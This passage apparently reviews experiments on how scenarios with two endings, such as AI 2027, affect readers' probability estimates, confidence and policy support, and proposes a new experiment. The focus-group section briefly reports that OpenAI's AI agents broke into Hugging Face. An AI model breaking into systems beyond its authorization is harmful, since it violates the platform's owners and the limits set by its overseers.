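Evidence from other kinds of choice is also mixed. Ding and Feldman cite an experiment in which researchers grouped applicants by a characteristic such as nationality or university, and professional recruiters picked a set that was more diverse on that characteristic. They also cite research in which people choosing sweets spread their choices across the bowls, however many there were. One attempt to repeat that finding failed and another succeeded.

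### Two endings and five

Someone who divided probability equally among the listed endings would give each ending 50% if there were two and 20% if there were five. If catastrophe is on both lists, adding three endings would lower its probability by 30 percentage points.

Most people have some opinion of their own, so they would move only part of the way. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* uses a model in which a judged probability is a weighted mixture of the person's own assessment and the equal share. For n listed outcomes, a simple version is:

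judged probability = (1 − w) × own assessment + w × 1/n

Here w is the strength of the drift toward equal shares, from 0 (no drift) to 1 (completely equal shares). Suppose, for illustration, that w is 0.3.

| Own assessment of catastrophe | Judged probability with two outcomes listed | With five outcomes listed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18.5% | 9.5% |
| 45% | 46.5% | 37.5% |
| 90% | 78% | 69% |

A two-way list makes the sceptic in the first row more worried and the pessimist in the last row less worried, so two-ending scenarios don't always exaggerate the danger. A longer list isn't neutral either, because its effect depends on which outcomes it adds. For example, a list of four different disasters and one success would push the total probability of disaster towards 80%.

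The drift would also make a decision seem to matter less. In the earlier worked example, catastrophe has a probability of 45% under racing and 15% under slowing, a gap of 30 points. If a reader drifted towards equal shares for each policy separately, with w still at 0.3, the probabilities would become 46.5% and 25.5% with two outcomes, and the gap would shrink to 21 points. With five outcomes, the gap would also be 21 points. Treating each ending as the certain result of a vote is the opposite mistake, because it widens the gap. A survey that asked only "How likely is the race ending?" could not distinguish these mistakes, so it would need to ask for the probability of catastrophe after each vote.

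The same formula could be used to correct for the drift. A survey could show two outcomes to a random half of its respondents and five to the other half. Equal shares would be 50% for the first group and 20% for the second, a difference of 30 points. If the groups' average probabilities of catastrophe were 46.5% and 37.5%, the 9-point difference would equal w times 30 points, so w would be 0.3 and the respondents' own average assessment would be 45%. This assumes that the drift is equally strong for both lists. A third group with a list of a different length could help to check that assumption.

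### Sorting evidence into two piles

People also tend to sort evidence that comes in degrees into two categories, even when no one has given them categories to use. Fisher and Keil named this tendency in *The Binary Bias* (2018), which reports six studies.

The Association for Psychological Science's press release *Binary Bias Distorts How We Integrate Information* describes the main task. Fisher and Keil randomly assigned 605 people to read about scientific reports, eyewitness testimony, social judgments or consumer reviews. Each person saw 17 claims about how two things were related. For example, one claim might be that a new medicine made hunger twice as likely, and another that it made hunger four times less likely. Participants then chose a rating to sum up the evidence. The researchers compared these ratings with an "imbalance score", the number of claims on one side minus the number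 on the other, with strong and weak claims counting equally. The ratings tracked this score and also depended on which claim people had seen first.

The imbalance score can have the wrong sign. If four reports show the medicine doubling the chance of hunger and three show it cutting the chance to a quarter, the score is +1, which suggests that the medicine makes people hungry. But the average effect across the seven reports (the geometric mean) is a reduction of about 18%.

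Fisher and Keil found the same pattern with bar charts, pie charts, dot plots and verbal descriptions, and when people compared menu prices or factories' carbon dioxide emissions. They concluded that other statistical features of the data could not explain it. Because the pattern appeared across so many tasks, it is unlikely to come from a quirk of any one chart or topic, although the same two researchers conducted all six studies.

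For AI policy, this suggests that people could merge outcomes even when a scenario keeps them separate. Someone who reads five endings might remember three as bad and two as good, and forget the difference between a recoverable accident and extinction. Similarly, ten expert forecasters who each expect a mildly good outcome might seem to outweigh five who expect extinction. As the previous section showed, merging outcomes like this can reverse the ranking of two policies. Adding more endings would not be enough to prevent this, and readers might also need help seeing how much the endings differ in value.

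### How far the results apply to AI scenarios

In most of these experiments, people had to give a number or a rating. Readers of AI 2027 don't have to, and many may finish it without dividing 100% between possible futures. If so, the tendency towards equal shares would not affect them until someone, such as a pollster or a colleague, asks which ending is more likely.

A story can have two endings without claiming that nothing else could happen, and AI 2027 makes no such claim. But a disclaimer probably helps less than one would hope. Unlike a story, the fault tree had a space for whatever was missing, and its instructions said that the list was incomplete, yet the students moved no more than 28% of the missing probability into that space.

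The drift was weaker among people who knew more, so it should be stronger in the general public than among AI researchers. But no one has experience with superintelligence the way a mechanic has experience with cars, and knowing how to train a model may not help much in judging what governments will do with it.

The experiments also leave out the decision that leads to each ending. Nobody in the car experiment chose between a policy that led to battery trouble and one that led to an empty tank. The results are fairly good evidence that readers will underestimate the probability of futures the story never mentions. They are weaker evidence that readers will move their estimates for each ending towards 50%, because that effect was modest in the larger replication. They give little reason to expect either error to change which policy people support, because that replication's one direct test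 of choices found no effect.

The fault-tree results suggest an easy remedy, which is to name the missing outcomes. Students who saw the full tree gave 39% of the probability to three branches that the other students largely failed to allow for. Scenario writers might get much of the same benefit by putting a short list of other possible outcomes beside the two endings, without writing a full story for each.

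## Experiments that give people a best case and a worst case

The experiments on fault trees and wording used bare lists of causes or outcomes, but researchers who study business forecasting have tested something closer to a scenario with two endings. People in their experiments read a short optimistic text and a short pessimistic one about the same product, then make a forecast. The texts are meant to remind people that the future could go either way. In most of these experiments, reading both texts did not make people more cautious, and in one it made their forecasts clearly worse.

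### The contrast effect

Goodwin, Gönül and colleagues (2019), in *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting*, came closest to testing the two-ending form. In two experiments, they asked people to forecast product demand and the level of a stock market index, assuming that a best-case or worst-case scenario came true. Some people had seen only that scenario, while others had also seen the opposite one.

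People who had seen both a best-case and a worst-case scenario gave more extreme forecasts than people who had seen only one, higher for the best case and lower for the worst. They were also more confident in their forecasts. This is the contrast effect, in which seeing a scenario beside its opposite changes how people judge it. The second scenario should make no difference, because the two describe different futures. For example, if a phone's best case is a run of excellent reviews and its worst case is the loss of a key supplier, anyone forecasting sales after excellent reviews can ignore the supplier.

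Part of the shift could be reasonable, because a phrase such as "strong demand" is vague and a second text may help readers guess what the writer means by it. But that alone doesn't explain why the forecasts for both scenarios moved outward.

These forecasts were about what would happen in each scenario, not how likely the scenario was. The contrast effect would therefore change an outcome's value in the expected-value formula, not its probability. A reader who sees both endings of AI 2027 might rate the slowdown ending higher than someone who reads it by itself, since readers can disagree about how good that ending is. Ratings of the race ending could change much less, because it ends in extinction, which readers would already rate as extremely bad.

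As a made-up example, suppose a reader considers only these two endings and thinks the good one has a 60% chance after a slowdown and a 40% chance after a race. Extinction is worth 0. If the reader values the good ending at 60, slowing scores 36 and racing scores 24, a difference of 12 points. If the contrast with extinction raises that value to 75, the scores are 45 and 30, a difference of 15. That increase would switch the reader's preference from racing to slowing if a slowdown also had drawbacks worth 13 points, such as later access to new medicines.

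AI 2027 would be easy to use in such an experiment because readers already choose an ending on its website. Researchers could randomly assign some people to read only the slowdown ending and others to read both, then ask everyone how good life would be in the slowdown ending.

### Two scenarios and a single forecast

Many readers will care more about a forecast of what will happen than about what each ending implies. In *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental*, Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019) studied such a forecast with 68 business students at Bilkent University in Turkey.

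The students saw charts of the weekly demand for six phones and tablets over 20 weeks. For each product, they forecast demand in week 21 and gave the probability that actual demand would be within 5% of their forecast. They also decided how many units of each product to make, with a total capacity of 750 units. One group had only the charts. The other two groups also read an optimistic and a pessimistic text about each product. For a phone called Product K, the optimistic text described good reviews and the pessimistic one described a dispute with the supplier of a key part. One of these two groups read weakly worded texts, in which demand might be slightly higher or somewhat lower. The other read strongly worded versions of the same stories.

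The researchers had generated the demand in each chart by adding random noise to 125 units, so 125 was the best forecast for every product and any apparent trend was due to chance.

| Information | Students | Average error, in units |
|---|---|---|
| Charts only | 23 | 16.88 |
| Charts and a weakly worded pair of scenarios | 23 | 24.27 |
| Charts and a strongly worded pair of scenarios | 22 | 23.37 |

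The scenarios raised the average error by 44% and 38%. The difference between the weak and strong versions was not statistically significant. Commercial forecasting software, using only the charts, had an average error of 10.67.

To find out why, Goodwin and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the students' answers. People who forecast from a chart usually give too much weight to the latest figure, and in this experiment the scenarios made that habit worse. Demand for Product K averaged about 122 units but fell to 99 in the last week. For a product like this, the model implies that students who had only the chart would forecast about 99 on average, as if the bad week would repeat. Students who also had the scenarios would forecast about 92 on average, as if demand would keep falling.

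In *Why/when can scenarios be harmful for judgmental demand forecasts*, Gönül, Goodwin and Oenkal (2020) argue that students favoured whichever scenario matched the latest movement in demand and discounted the other. If demand had just fallen, a supplier dispute gave students a reason to take the fall seriously. They describe the best case, with its good reviews, as a justification for treating a rise as a sign of better times, even though the worst case was on the same page.

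This explanation fits the data, but the evidence for it is indirect. No group read just one scenario about each product, so the experiment can't show whether students ignored the conflicting story or let it moderate their forecasts slightly. The scoring is also questionable, because it treated 125 as the right answer whatever the texts said, even though a student who believed in the supplier dispute had some reason to forecast lower demand. But this doesn't explain the main result, since nothing in the texts justified putting more weight on the last week's random movement.

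The scenarios also did not reduce overconfidence. The researchers used each student's stated confidence to work out how much the student seemed to think demand varied. For example, someone who is 80% sure that demand will be between 133 and 147 has an implied standard deviation (a measure of typical variation) of about 5.5 units. The true standard deviation was 12.5 for the three steady products and 25 for the three erratic ones. The average implied figure was between 4.8 and 6.3 in every group for both kinds of product, and the groups did not differ significantly.

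A perfectly informed student who forecast 125 would have been 38% sure of being within 5% for a steady product and 20% sure for an erratic one. A student with an implied standard deviation of 5 would have been about 79% sure. The conference slides *Judgmental adjustments and scenario use* (Önkal, Gönül and Goodwin, 2020) list lower overconfidence among this experiment's findings, but the figures in the paper don't support that.

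Worse forecasts led to worse production plans. With their plans, students without scenarios would have sold 665 units on average, compared with 628 and 643 for the other two groups. When the researchers replaced each student's forecasts with the software's and adjusted every plan to use exactly 750 units, the groups no longer differed significantly, so the forecasts seem to have caused most of the difference in sales.

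The students still rated the scenarios above 4 on a scale from 1 to 5 for usefulness in making forecasts. If readers feel that a pair of AI endings clarified the issues, that is therefore weak evidence that the endings improved their judgment.

For AI, recent news could have the same effect as the latest figure on the chart. Readers may think the race ending explains a month of safety incidents, or that the slowdown ending explains a month in which governments cooperate. They would then give the news more weight than before, despite having read both endings. But AI news does not vary randomly around a fixed average, so if incidents are becoming more common, readers may be right to give the latest ones extra weight.

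### Why confidence rose in some studies and fell in others

Researchers disagreed about the effect of scenarios on confidence long before 2019. Schnaars and Topol (1987) gave people a sales history with an optimistic, a pessimistic and a middle scenario. According to the review by Goodwin and colleagues, people became more confident in their forecasts but not more accurate.

Kuhn and Sniezek (1996), in *Confidence and uncertainty in judgmental forecasting*, gave 186 people one scenario, two or none, then asked them for forecasts covering the next fifty years. The topics included the murder rate in Chicago and the number of major league baseball teams. Reading any scenario raised confidence, and people who had read two conflicting scenarios were no less confident than people who had read one.

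In *Scenarios as channels of forecast advice* (2013), Önkal, Sayim and Gönül gave people a demand history and a computer model's forecast, along with a best case, a worst case, both or neither. Scenarios again made people more confident, this time about the range within which demand would fall.

Schoemaker (1993), who studied strategic decisions, found instead that thinking about several scenarios made people less confident. In *People Focus on Optimistic Scenarios and Disregard Pessimistic Scenarios*, Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues (2000) noted that confidence had risen in the earlier studies where researchers supplied the scenarios and fallen in those where people wrote their own.

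| Experiment | Who wrote the scenarios | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Schnaars and Topol | Researchers | Rose |
| Kuhn and Sniezek | Researchers | Rose, whether people read one scenario or two |
| Önkal and colleagues | Researchers | Rose |
| Goodwin and colleagues, contrast experiments | Researchers | Higher with two opposite scenarios than with one |
| Goodwin and colleagues, phones and tablets | Researchers | No significant change in overconfidence |
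| Schoemaker | Participants | Fell |

People may find their own scenarios more plausible and more relevant to their concerns than ones they are given. If so, reading AI 2027 may raise people's confidence, as reading scenarios did in some studies, while taking part in a tabletop exercise like those behind it may lower it. But this pattern comes from comparing separate studies, which also differed in their subjects and tasks. A proper test would randomly assign people to read or write scenarios and keep everything else the same.

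The studies also measured different things. Kuhn and Sniezek distinguished confidence, which is how sure people feel about a forecast, from subjective uncertainty, which shows in the range of values they consider possible. Someone can give a very wide range and feel sure about it. In their experiment, the number and type of scenarios affected subjective uncertainty, but a second, conflicting scenario did not lower confidence. Anyone testing an AI scenario should therefore ask for a range of outcomes as well as a confidence rating.

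The effect of scenarios may also depend on what other information people have. In the 2013 experiment, people could adjust a model's forecast, and Önkal and colleagues report that scenarios made their adjustments smaller. The students with the phones and tablets had no such forecast, and scenarios made them rely more on the latest week. This may be because scenarios strengthen people's attachment to whatever starting point they already have. If so, presenting the same two AI endings with a careful estimate of the probabilities could do less harm than presenting them alone.

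### Why people ignore their own worst case

A pessimistic scenario can counteract optimism only if people take it seriously. Newby-Clark and colleagues tested this in five experiments, mainly by asking students when they would finish a real assignment due within three weeks. They could then compare the predictions with when the students actually finished.

In the first experiment, 78 students each wrote a best-case, worst-case or realistic scenario for their assignment. Students who wrote a worst case said they would finish about 0.7 days late on average if it came true. But their predictions of when they would really finish did not differ significantly from those of the other students. Across the three groups, students expected to finish 1.35 days early on average and actually finished almost exactly at the deadline. Although none of them expected to be late, 20% finished after the deadline.

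Perhaps the students dismissed these worst cases because they were far-fetched. In the second experiment, 107 students wrote a scenario of how they would complete an assignment, then a second and a third in which events went differently. The later scenarios were more pessimistic, although the researchers had not asked for pessimism. Only the first scenario was significantly related to the students' final predictions, which suggests that they gave the later ones little weight.

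The third experiment is the most relevant to two-ending scenarios. Some students wrote a best case and then a worst case, others wrote them in the reverse order, and a control group wrote neither.

| Prediction or result | Average days before the deadline |
|---|---|
| If the best case happened | 2.86 |
| If the worst case happened | 0.38 |
| Final prediction, all groups | 1.83 |
| Actual completion, all groups | 0.70 |

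Writing both a best-case and a worst-case scenario did not significantly change students' final predictions, whichever scenario came first. The best-case dates predicted their final answers, and the worst-case dates added no significant predictive power. Giving the worst cases so little weight was a mistake, because they were closer to what happened.

The last two experiments examined why people disregard pessimistic scenarios. In the fourth, 98 students wrote scenarios about filing their tax returns, and the researchers varied how plausible and how optimistic these were. Plausibility changed the effect of optimistic scenarios but not of pessimistic ones, so the students disregarded pessimistic scenarios even when they were plausible. In the fifth, people did take pessimistic scenarios into account when they predicted when someone else would finish. That suggests people disregard pessimistic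 scenarios about their own plans because they don't want to believe them.

This helps explain why the phone and tablet experiment had a different result. The students in it had no personal stake in the products, and Goodwin and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in how far their forecasts leaned towards high or low demand. The scenarios pushed forecasts up for some products and down for others, depending on the latest week's figure.

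An AI scenario could have either effect, depending on who reads it. Executives deciding whether their own company can safely continue are much like students predicting their own assignments, so they may read the race ending and still plan for success. Outside researchers and officials are more like the observers in the fifth experiment. But everyone has a personal stake in whether humanity survives, and it isn't clear how much ordinary readers see an AI company's mistakes as part of their own future.

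### Three scenarios and the middle one

Adding a third scenario can avoid a two-way split. OTexts' *Scenario forecasting*, part of an online textbook, describes a best, a middle and a worst case as the usual set. A common worry is that people will treat the middle case as the forecast and forget the other two. Goodwin and colleagues gave their students no middle scenario because they wanted to draw attention to what might cause extremely high or low demand.

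These experiments provide little direct evidence for this worry. Schnaars and Topol did include a middle scenario, and confidence rose, as one would expect if people had settled on it. But confidence also rose in experiments with one or two scenarios, so a middle scenario isn't needed to explain the rise. When Newby-Clark and colleagues asked students for three scenarios, the students relied on the first one they wrote, which was usually the most optimistic. This shows that people considering three possibilities won't always pick the one in between, but it doesn't rule out an effect of labels, because none of the scenarios had a label such as "middle".

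To test the claim properly, researchers could give one group only the best and worst cases and another group those two plus a middle scenario. They would need to ask both groups for a single best guess and for the probabilities of very good and very bad outcomes. Those probabilities would be lower in the second group if the middle scenario diverted attention from the extremes, but might not be if it only gave people a more sensible best guess.

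The worry deserves attention even without much evidence, because the mistake could be serious. In the earlier five-outcome example, an official who planned only for the muddled outcome would score both policies at 50 and see no reason to prefer either, although slowing was 8.5 points better overall.

The writer's choice of extremes also determines what counts as the middle. One writer could put a disaster from which humanity recovers between extinction and flourishing, and another could put a permanent dictatorship there. Readers drawn to the middle ending would expect quite different futures, although neither writer said which outcome was likely. Four endings would leave no single one in the middle, but readers might then choose a favourite on some other basis, such as which one they read first.

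### From phone sales to AI policy

Most of the detailed evidence comes from students, and the texts were usually very short, such as the one-paragraph scenarios for Product K. AI 2027 is far longer and explains how each step leads to the next, which could make both endings more persuasive or give readers more reasons to question them. Participants in the phone and tablet experiment also answered questions about the following week, for which 20 earlier weeks were a useful guide. There are no earlier transitions to superintelligence to use in the same way.

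Some of these differences make the results less relevant to AI, but others may not. With so little past data, readers would have less to rely on besides the stories. But people who have followed AI for years may have firm opinions that a pair of endings hardly affects. The experiments don't show which of these matters more.

Discussion may help with some of the problems. Goodwin and colleagues suggest having two independent groups work on the optimistic and pessimistic scenarios separately, or appointing people to argue for whichever scenario a group is neglecting. In a follow-up study, Önkal and colleagues gave each of 118 people either optimistic or pessimistic scenarios, then paired people who had read opposite kinds. Each pair had to agree on forecasts for 18 products. Strong wording significantly affected the individual forecasts, unlike in the phone and tablet experiment, perhaps because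 nobody had an opposing text to consider. The effect of strongly worded optimistic texts on a pair's forecasts depended on how strongly the other person's pessimistic texts were worded. A meeting about AI policy might likewise favour whichever ending has the more forceful advocate.

A larger limitation is that making a forecast differs from choosing a policy. The production plans in the phone and tablet experiment were the closest thing to a policy, but no plan could cause or prevent a supplier dispute. *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (2017) provides better evidence on choices. Its participants used a decision tool to explore a large set of options. Those who worked with scenarios chose robust strategies (ones that do well across the full range of uncertainties) more often than those who worked with forecasts, largely because they paid more attention to the worst cases. However, participants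 had many options to compare, while the committee in AI 2027 votes on two in the end.

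## Experiments on stories of the future and support for policies

AI 2027 has a whistleblower, a close vote and, in one ending, drones hunting down survivors, so readers may respond to it differently than to the short, dry scenarios in the forecasting experiments. Researchers have tested whether vivid accounts of the future change people's beliefs and the policies they support. These accounts often make a future feel closer or provoke stronger emotions, but their effect on policy support ranges from none to fairly large.

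### Why a detailed story can seem likely

People often judge how likely an event is by how easily they can imagine it. Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked students before the 1976 American election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Students who imagined Carter winning thought he was more likely to win than students who imagined Ford winning did, although imagining the result gave them no new evidence.

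Imagining an event can also make it seem less likely. Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (2012), in *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*, found that imagining a disease made it seem more likely when it was easy to picture and less likely when it was hard to picture. In the race ending of AI 2027, the leaked memo and the narrow committee vote are easy to picture because similar events are familiar from political news, but the bargain between two superintelligent AIs is much harder.

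Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that many people find AI 2027 unrealistic, and therefore easy to dismiss, because they have a poor sense of exponential growth. The paper does not test this claim.

A real event can make a warning easier to imagine. *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), by the consultancy Engagious, describes focus groups that heard scripts about AI risk. Between two rounds, details emerged of how OpenAI's AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The consultants added the incident to their script, and warnings that had sounded like fearmongering in the first round seemed plausible in the second. Focus groups are not a controlled experiment, though. The break-in was also both a vivid image and evidence about AI risk, so participants may have had good reason to take the warnings more seriously.

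Detail can also mislead people into judging a combination of events more probable than one of those events alone. In a study from the early 1980s, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters to estimate the probability of a break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. Forecasters asked about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break in relations gave a higher probability than those asked about a break for any reason.

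An invented example shows the same mistake with AI. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that humans will lose control of AI in the next decade. She also thinks that in 30% of those cases, China will first steal an American model and set off a race. The full story of theft, race and loss of control has a probability of 6% (0.2 × 0.3). If she finds the story so convincing that she gives it 25%, she contradicts her own 20% estimate, because humans lose control in every future where the story comes true.

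A story can still change someone's mind for good reasons. If a reader had never considered theft as a route to disaster, she might raise her estimate for loss of control from 20% to 30%, and an estimate of 25% for the full story would then at least be consistent. Researchers therefore need to ask about the broad outcome as well as the detailed story. Each ending of AI 2027 requires many events to all happen, so a reader could overestimate the probability of both endings and underestimate futures that no story describes.

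### Letters from two climate futures

*AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2026) tested vivid stories about climate change in a randomised experiment. The main analysis covered 1,654 American parents, who all read about two versions of 2050, one after strong climate policies and one after limited action. The control group read a formal policy report, another group read a letter from an imaginary person living in 2050, and the rest read a letter that seemed to come from their own child. An AI system wrote the letters, using details such as the child's name and age for the personal version.

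The letters had no detectable effect on support for a package of climate policies. On a scale from 1 to 7, average support was 0.01 points lower with the stranger's letter than with the report, and 0.05 points lower with the child's letter. The 95% confidence intervals ruled out an increase of more than 0.18 points for either letter. Neither donations to a tree-planting charity nor support for any of the eight individual policies rose significantly.

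Parents who read the letters did feel more empathy for people living in 2050, and they rated the good future as better and the bad future as worse. This resembles the contrast effect, but the control group had also seen both futures, so seeing them together can't by itself explain the wider gap in ratings.

Parents also thought the good future was less likely after reading a letter, by 0.42 points on a seven-point scale for the stranger's letter and 0.30 points for the child's. The perceived likelihood of the bad future barely changed. These shifts are small and come from an analysis the researchers had not planned. Powdthavee and colleagues suggest that showing contrasting outcomes together may make success seem harder to achieve, but their experiment can't test this because they assigned no one to read about only one future.

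Parents' opinions of the two futures were strongly associated with their support for climate policy. The table shows how much support changed with each extra point on a seven-point scale, holding the other opinions constant.

| Opinion | Associated change in policy support |
|---|---|
| The future with climate action is better | +0.62 |
| The future without it is better | −0.22 |
| The future with climate action is more likely | +0.25 |
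| The future without it is more likely | +0.18 |

The researchers randomly assigned the texts but not the parents' opinions of the futures, so the link between those opinions and support for climate policy doesn't establish that a more attractive picture of success wins support. Someone who already supports climate policy will probably like a future that has it, so the support may cause the rating. Political identity could also influence both. There may be a sign of this in the last two rows, where support was higher among parents who thought either future was likely, although the two futures are opposites. Perhaps people who take climate change seriously find both descriptions more believable.

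The results for empathy show how misleading such associations can be. The stranger's letter raised empathy by 0.63 points, and each point of empathy was associated with 0.52 points more policy support. If empathy increased support at that rate, the letter should have added about 0.33 points of support through empathy, but its overall effect on support was almost exactly zero. Either the letter also reduced support in some other way by about the same amount, or empathy affects support much less than the association suggests.

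Another weakness of the experiment is that the analysis included only parents who opened both futures. The researchers had planned this exclusion, but it affected the groups unequally. If the groups started at about the same size, the analysis kept roughly 82% of the control group but only 59% of the parents assigned a letter from their child. Parents who finish such a letter may differ from those who finish a policy report, so the groups may not have been fully comparable.

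### The As-If Machine

Stories had a larger effect on attitudes in one of two experiments where people helped write them. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI tool that asks about someone's life, writes the opening of a story in which a policy problem affects them, and suggests short continuations as they write the rest.

In the first experiment, with 1,007 people, the treatment group used the tool to write about waiting 14 months for a medical specialist because of cuts to science funding. In the second, with 894 people, the treatment group wrote about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted their daily lives. In each experiment, one comparison group read an expert-written story on the same issue, and the other used the tool to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The table gives the tool's effects in standard deviations.

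| Outcome | Compared with | Science funding | Satellite security |
|---|---|---|---|
| How close the risk felt | Expert's story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| How close the risk felt | Unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Support for the policy | Expert's story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Support for the policy | Unrelated writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

The tool made both risks feel closer by almost the same amount, but it changed attitudes much more for satellites. If attitudes follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.54 means the average person who used the tool was more supportive than about 71% of those who read the expert's story. For science funding, the equivalent figure is about 56%.

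Ashkinaze and colleagues think this is because people had already made up their minds about science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage in the previous two years. In the first experiment, the tool had almost no effect on attitudes among people who knew more about science funding, but it had effects of 0.32 and 0.21 standard deviations among those who knew little.

This explanation is plausible, but the experiments differed in other ways. The researchers measured attitudes to science funding with two questions, about the benefits of science and the share of the budget it should get. For satellites they used seven, some of which asked whether people would oppose a politician who cut funding. In the science experiment, the expert's story described a girl whose cancer was cured, while people using the tool wrote about a harm, so the comparison mixed a change of tone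 with a change of format. In the satellite experiment, both stories described an attack.

AI policy may resemble both cases. Many people have a general opinion about regulating AI, but fewer have one about, say, limits on computing power. If Ashkinaze and colleagues are right, an AI scenario should change opinions about unfamiliar measures more than opinions about regulation in general.

Detail sometimes made the stories less effective. Some people refused to believe in a 14-month wait, and one found the satellite story "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Others became absorbed in their own predicament and thought less about the policy. Similarly, a reader could be gripped by the committee's vote in AI 2027 without asking whether slowing down would reduce the risk.

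### Experiments on AI risk itself

Some critics worry that warnings about extinction distract people from harms that AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw five news headlines with short introductions, all about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, except for a control group that saw none.

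The catastrophic headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had seen them rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that was just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. In the larger third experiment, the difference was close to zero and in the opposite direction.

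This is good evidence against a simple form of the distraction argument. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the evidence does not show what happens in institutions. A regulator with a small staff may neglect discrimination by AI systems while preparing for superintelligence, even if the public worries about both.

Johanna's Oxford dissertation, *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* ("x-risk" means existential risk), came closer to comparing a hopeful ending with a catastrophic one. It describes an experiment with 1,200 Americans. Three groups read articles explaining that AI could cause a catastrophe, and a control group read nothing. The fearful article covered only the risks, the hopeful one emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope.

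The fearful article raised people's estimates of the risk most, followed by the mixed article and then the hopeful one. The fearful article also increased support for a six-month pause in AI development the most. All three articles increased support for a federal AI regulator. The hopeful article had the highest average, but the differences between the articles were not significant. Johanna attributes the hopeful article's success partly to readers' belief that regulation would work, but the experiment did not vary that belief separately.

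Hopeful messages about AI can also reduce support for regulation. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports an experiment with 2,142 Americans. Positive messages about AI's effects on the environment made people more optimistic about those effects, less supportive of regulation and more supportive of subsidies for adopting AI.

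These results are compatible if support for regulation depends on why people are hopeful. People have less reason to regulate AI if they hear that it is good for the environment, and more if they hear that safety measures can work. AI 2027's slowdown ending mainly conveys the second message, because its good outcome follows a decision to intervene. But a reader who remembers only the cures and the end of poverty could see the ending as a reason to build superintelligence sooner.

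A frightening scenario might also make cooperation seem more likely. *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* describes a pilot experiment in which 42 people estimated the chances of four cooperative actions by the United States and China. About half first read about a hypothetical national crisis driven by AI. The result pointed towards higher estimates in that group, but the sample was far too small to settle the question.

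Predicting that a danger will arrive sooner seems to have little effect on policy views. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes a March 2024 experiment by Menon and Zhang. Some people read that experts expected job-threatening AI in 2026, others in 2030 or 2060, and a control group received no date. An early date did not make people significantly more alarmed than a late one, and policy preferences hardly changed. At least for jobs, putting an early year in a scenario may matter less than its writers and critics expect.

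People who are new to the subject may be easier to persuade. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of 89 people before and after a talk at Harvard about Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. It rose by 12 percentage points among people who had heard a little about the arguments before the talk, and fell by 4 points among the ten who called themselves experts. The study had no control group, the audience had chosen to attend, and Soares both gave the talk and co-wrote the paper.

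In the question, Kestin and Soares asked people to assume that AI companies would continue largely unimpeded, and they did not ask a matching question about a slowdown. So their results can't show whether the talk made people think that slowing down would help more, or that the situation was worse whatever anyone did.

AI experts were also hard to persuade in a randomised test. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 experts and randomly assigned each of them one of four texts to read. These included a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, a more conventional argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and a neutral news article. The texts did not clearly differ in how much they changed the experts' beliefs. Only 87 experts continued past the reading, or about 22 for each text, so the survey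 could have detected only large differences.

Even a story that changes beliefs may not make people act. Trippenbach and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans to compare 18 messages about AI and choose those most and least likely to make them take action, such as signing a petition. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk did worst. The test ranked messages against one another, so it doesn't show that warnings about extinction have no effect. The messages were also too brief to explain, as a scenario can, how a catastrophe might happen.

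### The missing experiment

A two-ending AI scenario tells a vivid story and presents only two outcomes, and each of these features could affect readers separately. The climate letters varied how vivid the futures were but always presented two, while the fault-tree experiments varied the number of outcomes without using stories. If reading AI 2027 made someone more supportive of a slowdown, the cause could be vivid details such as the drones, the limit of two endings, or both.

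Researchers could separate these effects by giving readers the same AI storyline up to the branch point and then varying what follows. Some would read only the race ending, some only the slowdown ending, some both, and some both plus three others, which could be permanent authoritarian control, a muddled outcome and recoverable harm. Half of each group would read vivid stories and half plain summaries of the same events. A control group would read no scenario.

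| Comparison | What it would measure |
|---|---|
| Vivid and plain versions of the same endings | The effect of vividness |
| Race ending alone and both endings | The effect of adding hope |
| Slowdown ending alone and both endings | The effect of adding catastrophe |
| Two endings and five | The effect of adding intermediate outcomes |

Five full stories would take longer to read than two, but shortening them would make each less vivid. The plain summaries would help, because they could cover each ending in a few sentences. It would also be worth testing a different set of five, such as four disasters and one success, to check whether the number of endings matters apart from their content.

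Researchers should first ask open-ended questions about what else could happen and what governments could do, because showing participants a list beforehand would give every group the same ideas. Raters who don't know which version each participant read could then count the options participants suggested, such as an earlier treaty or independent inspections. Next, every participant would estimate the probability of the same five outcomes, plus "something else", first if the company continued and then if it slowed down. Giving everyone the same list would prevent differences in list length from affecting the comparison between groups.

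Participants would then choose between several policies and rate how good or bad each outcome would be. These ratings would help show whether a change in policy choice came from different probabilities or different values. A small decision with real money, like the donations in the climate experiment, would test whether people act on their answers. A second survey some weeks later would show whether any effect lasted.

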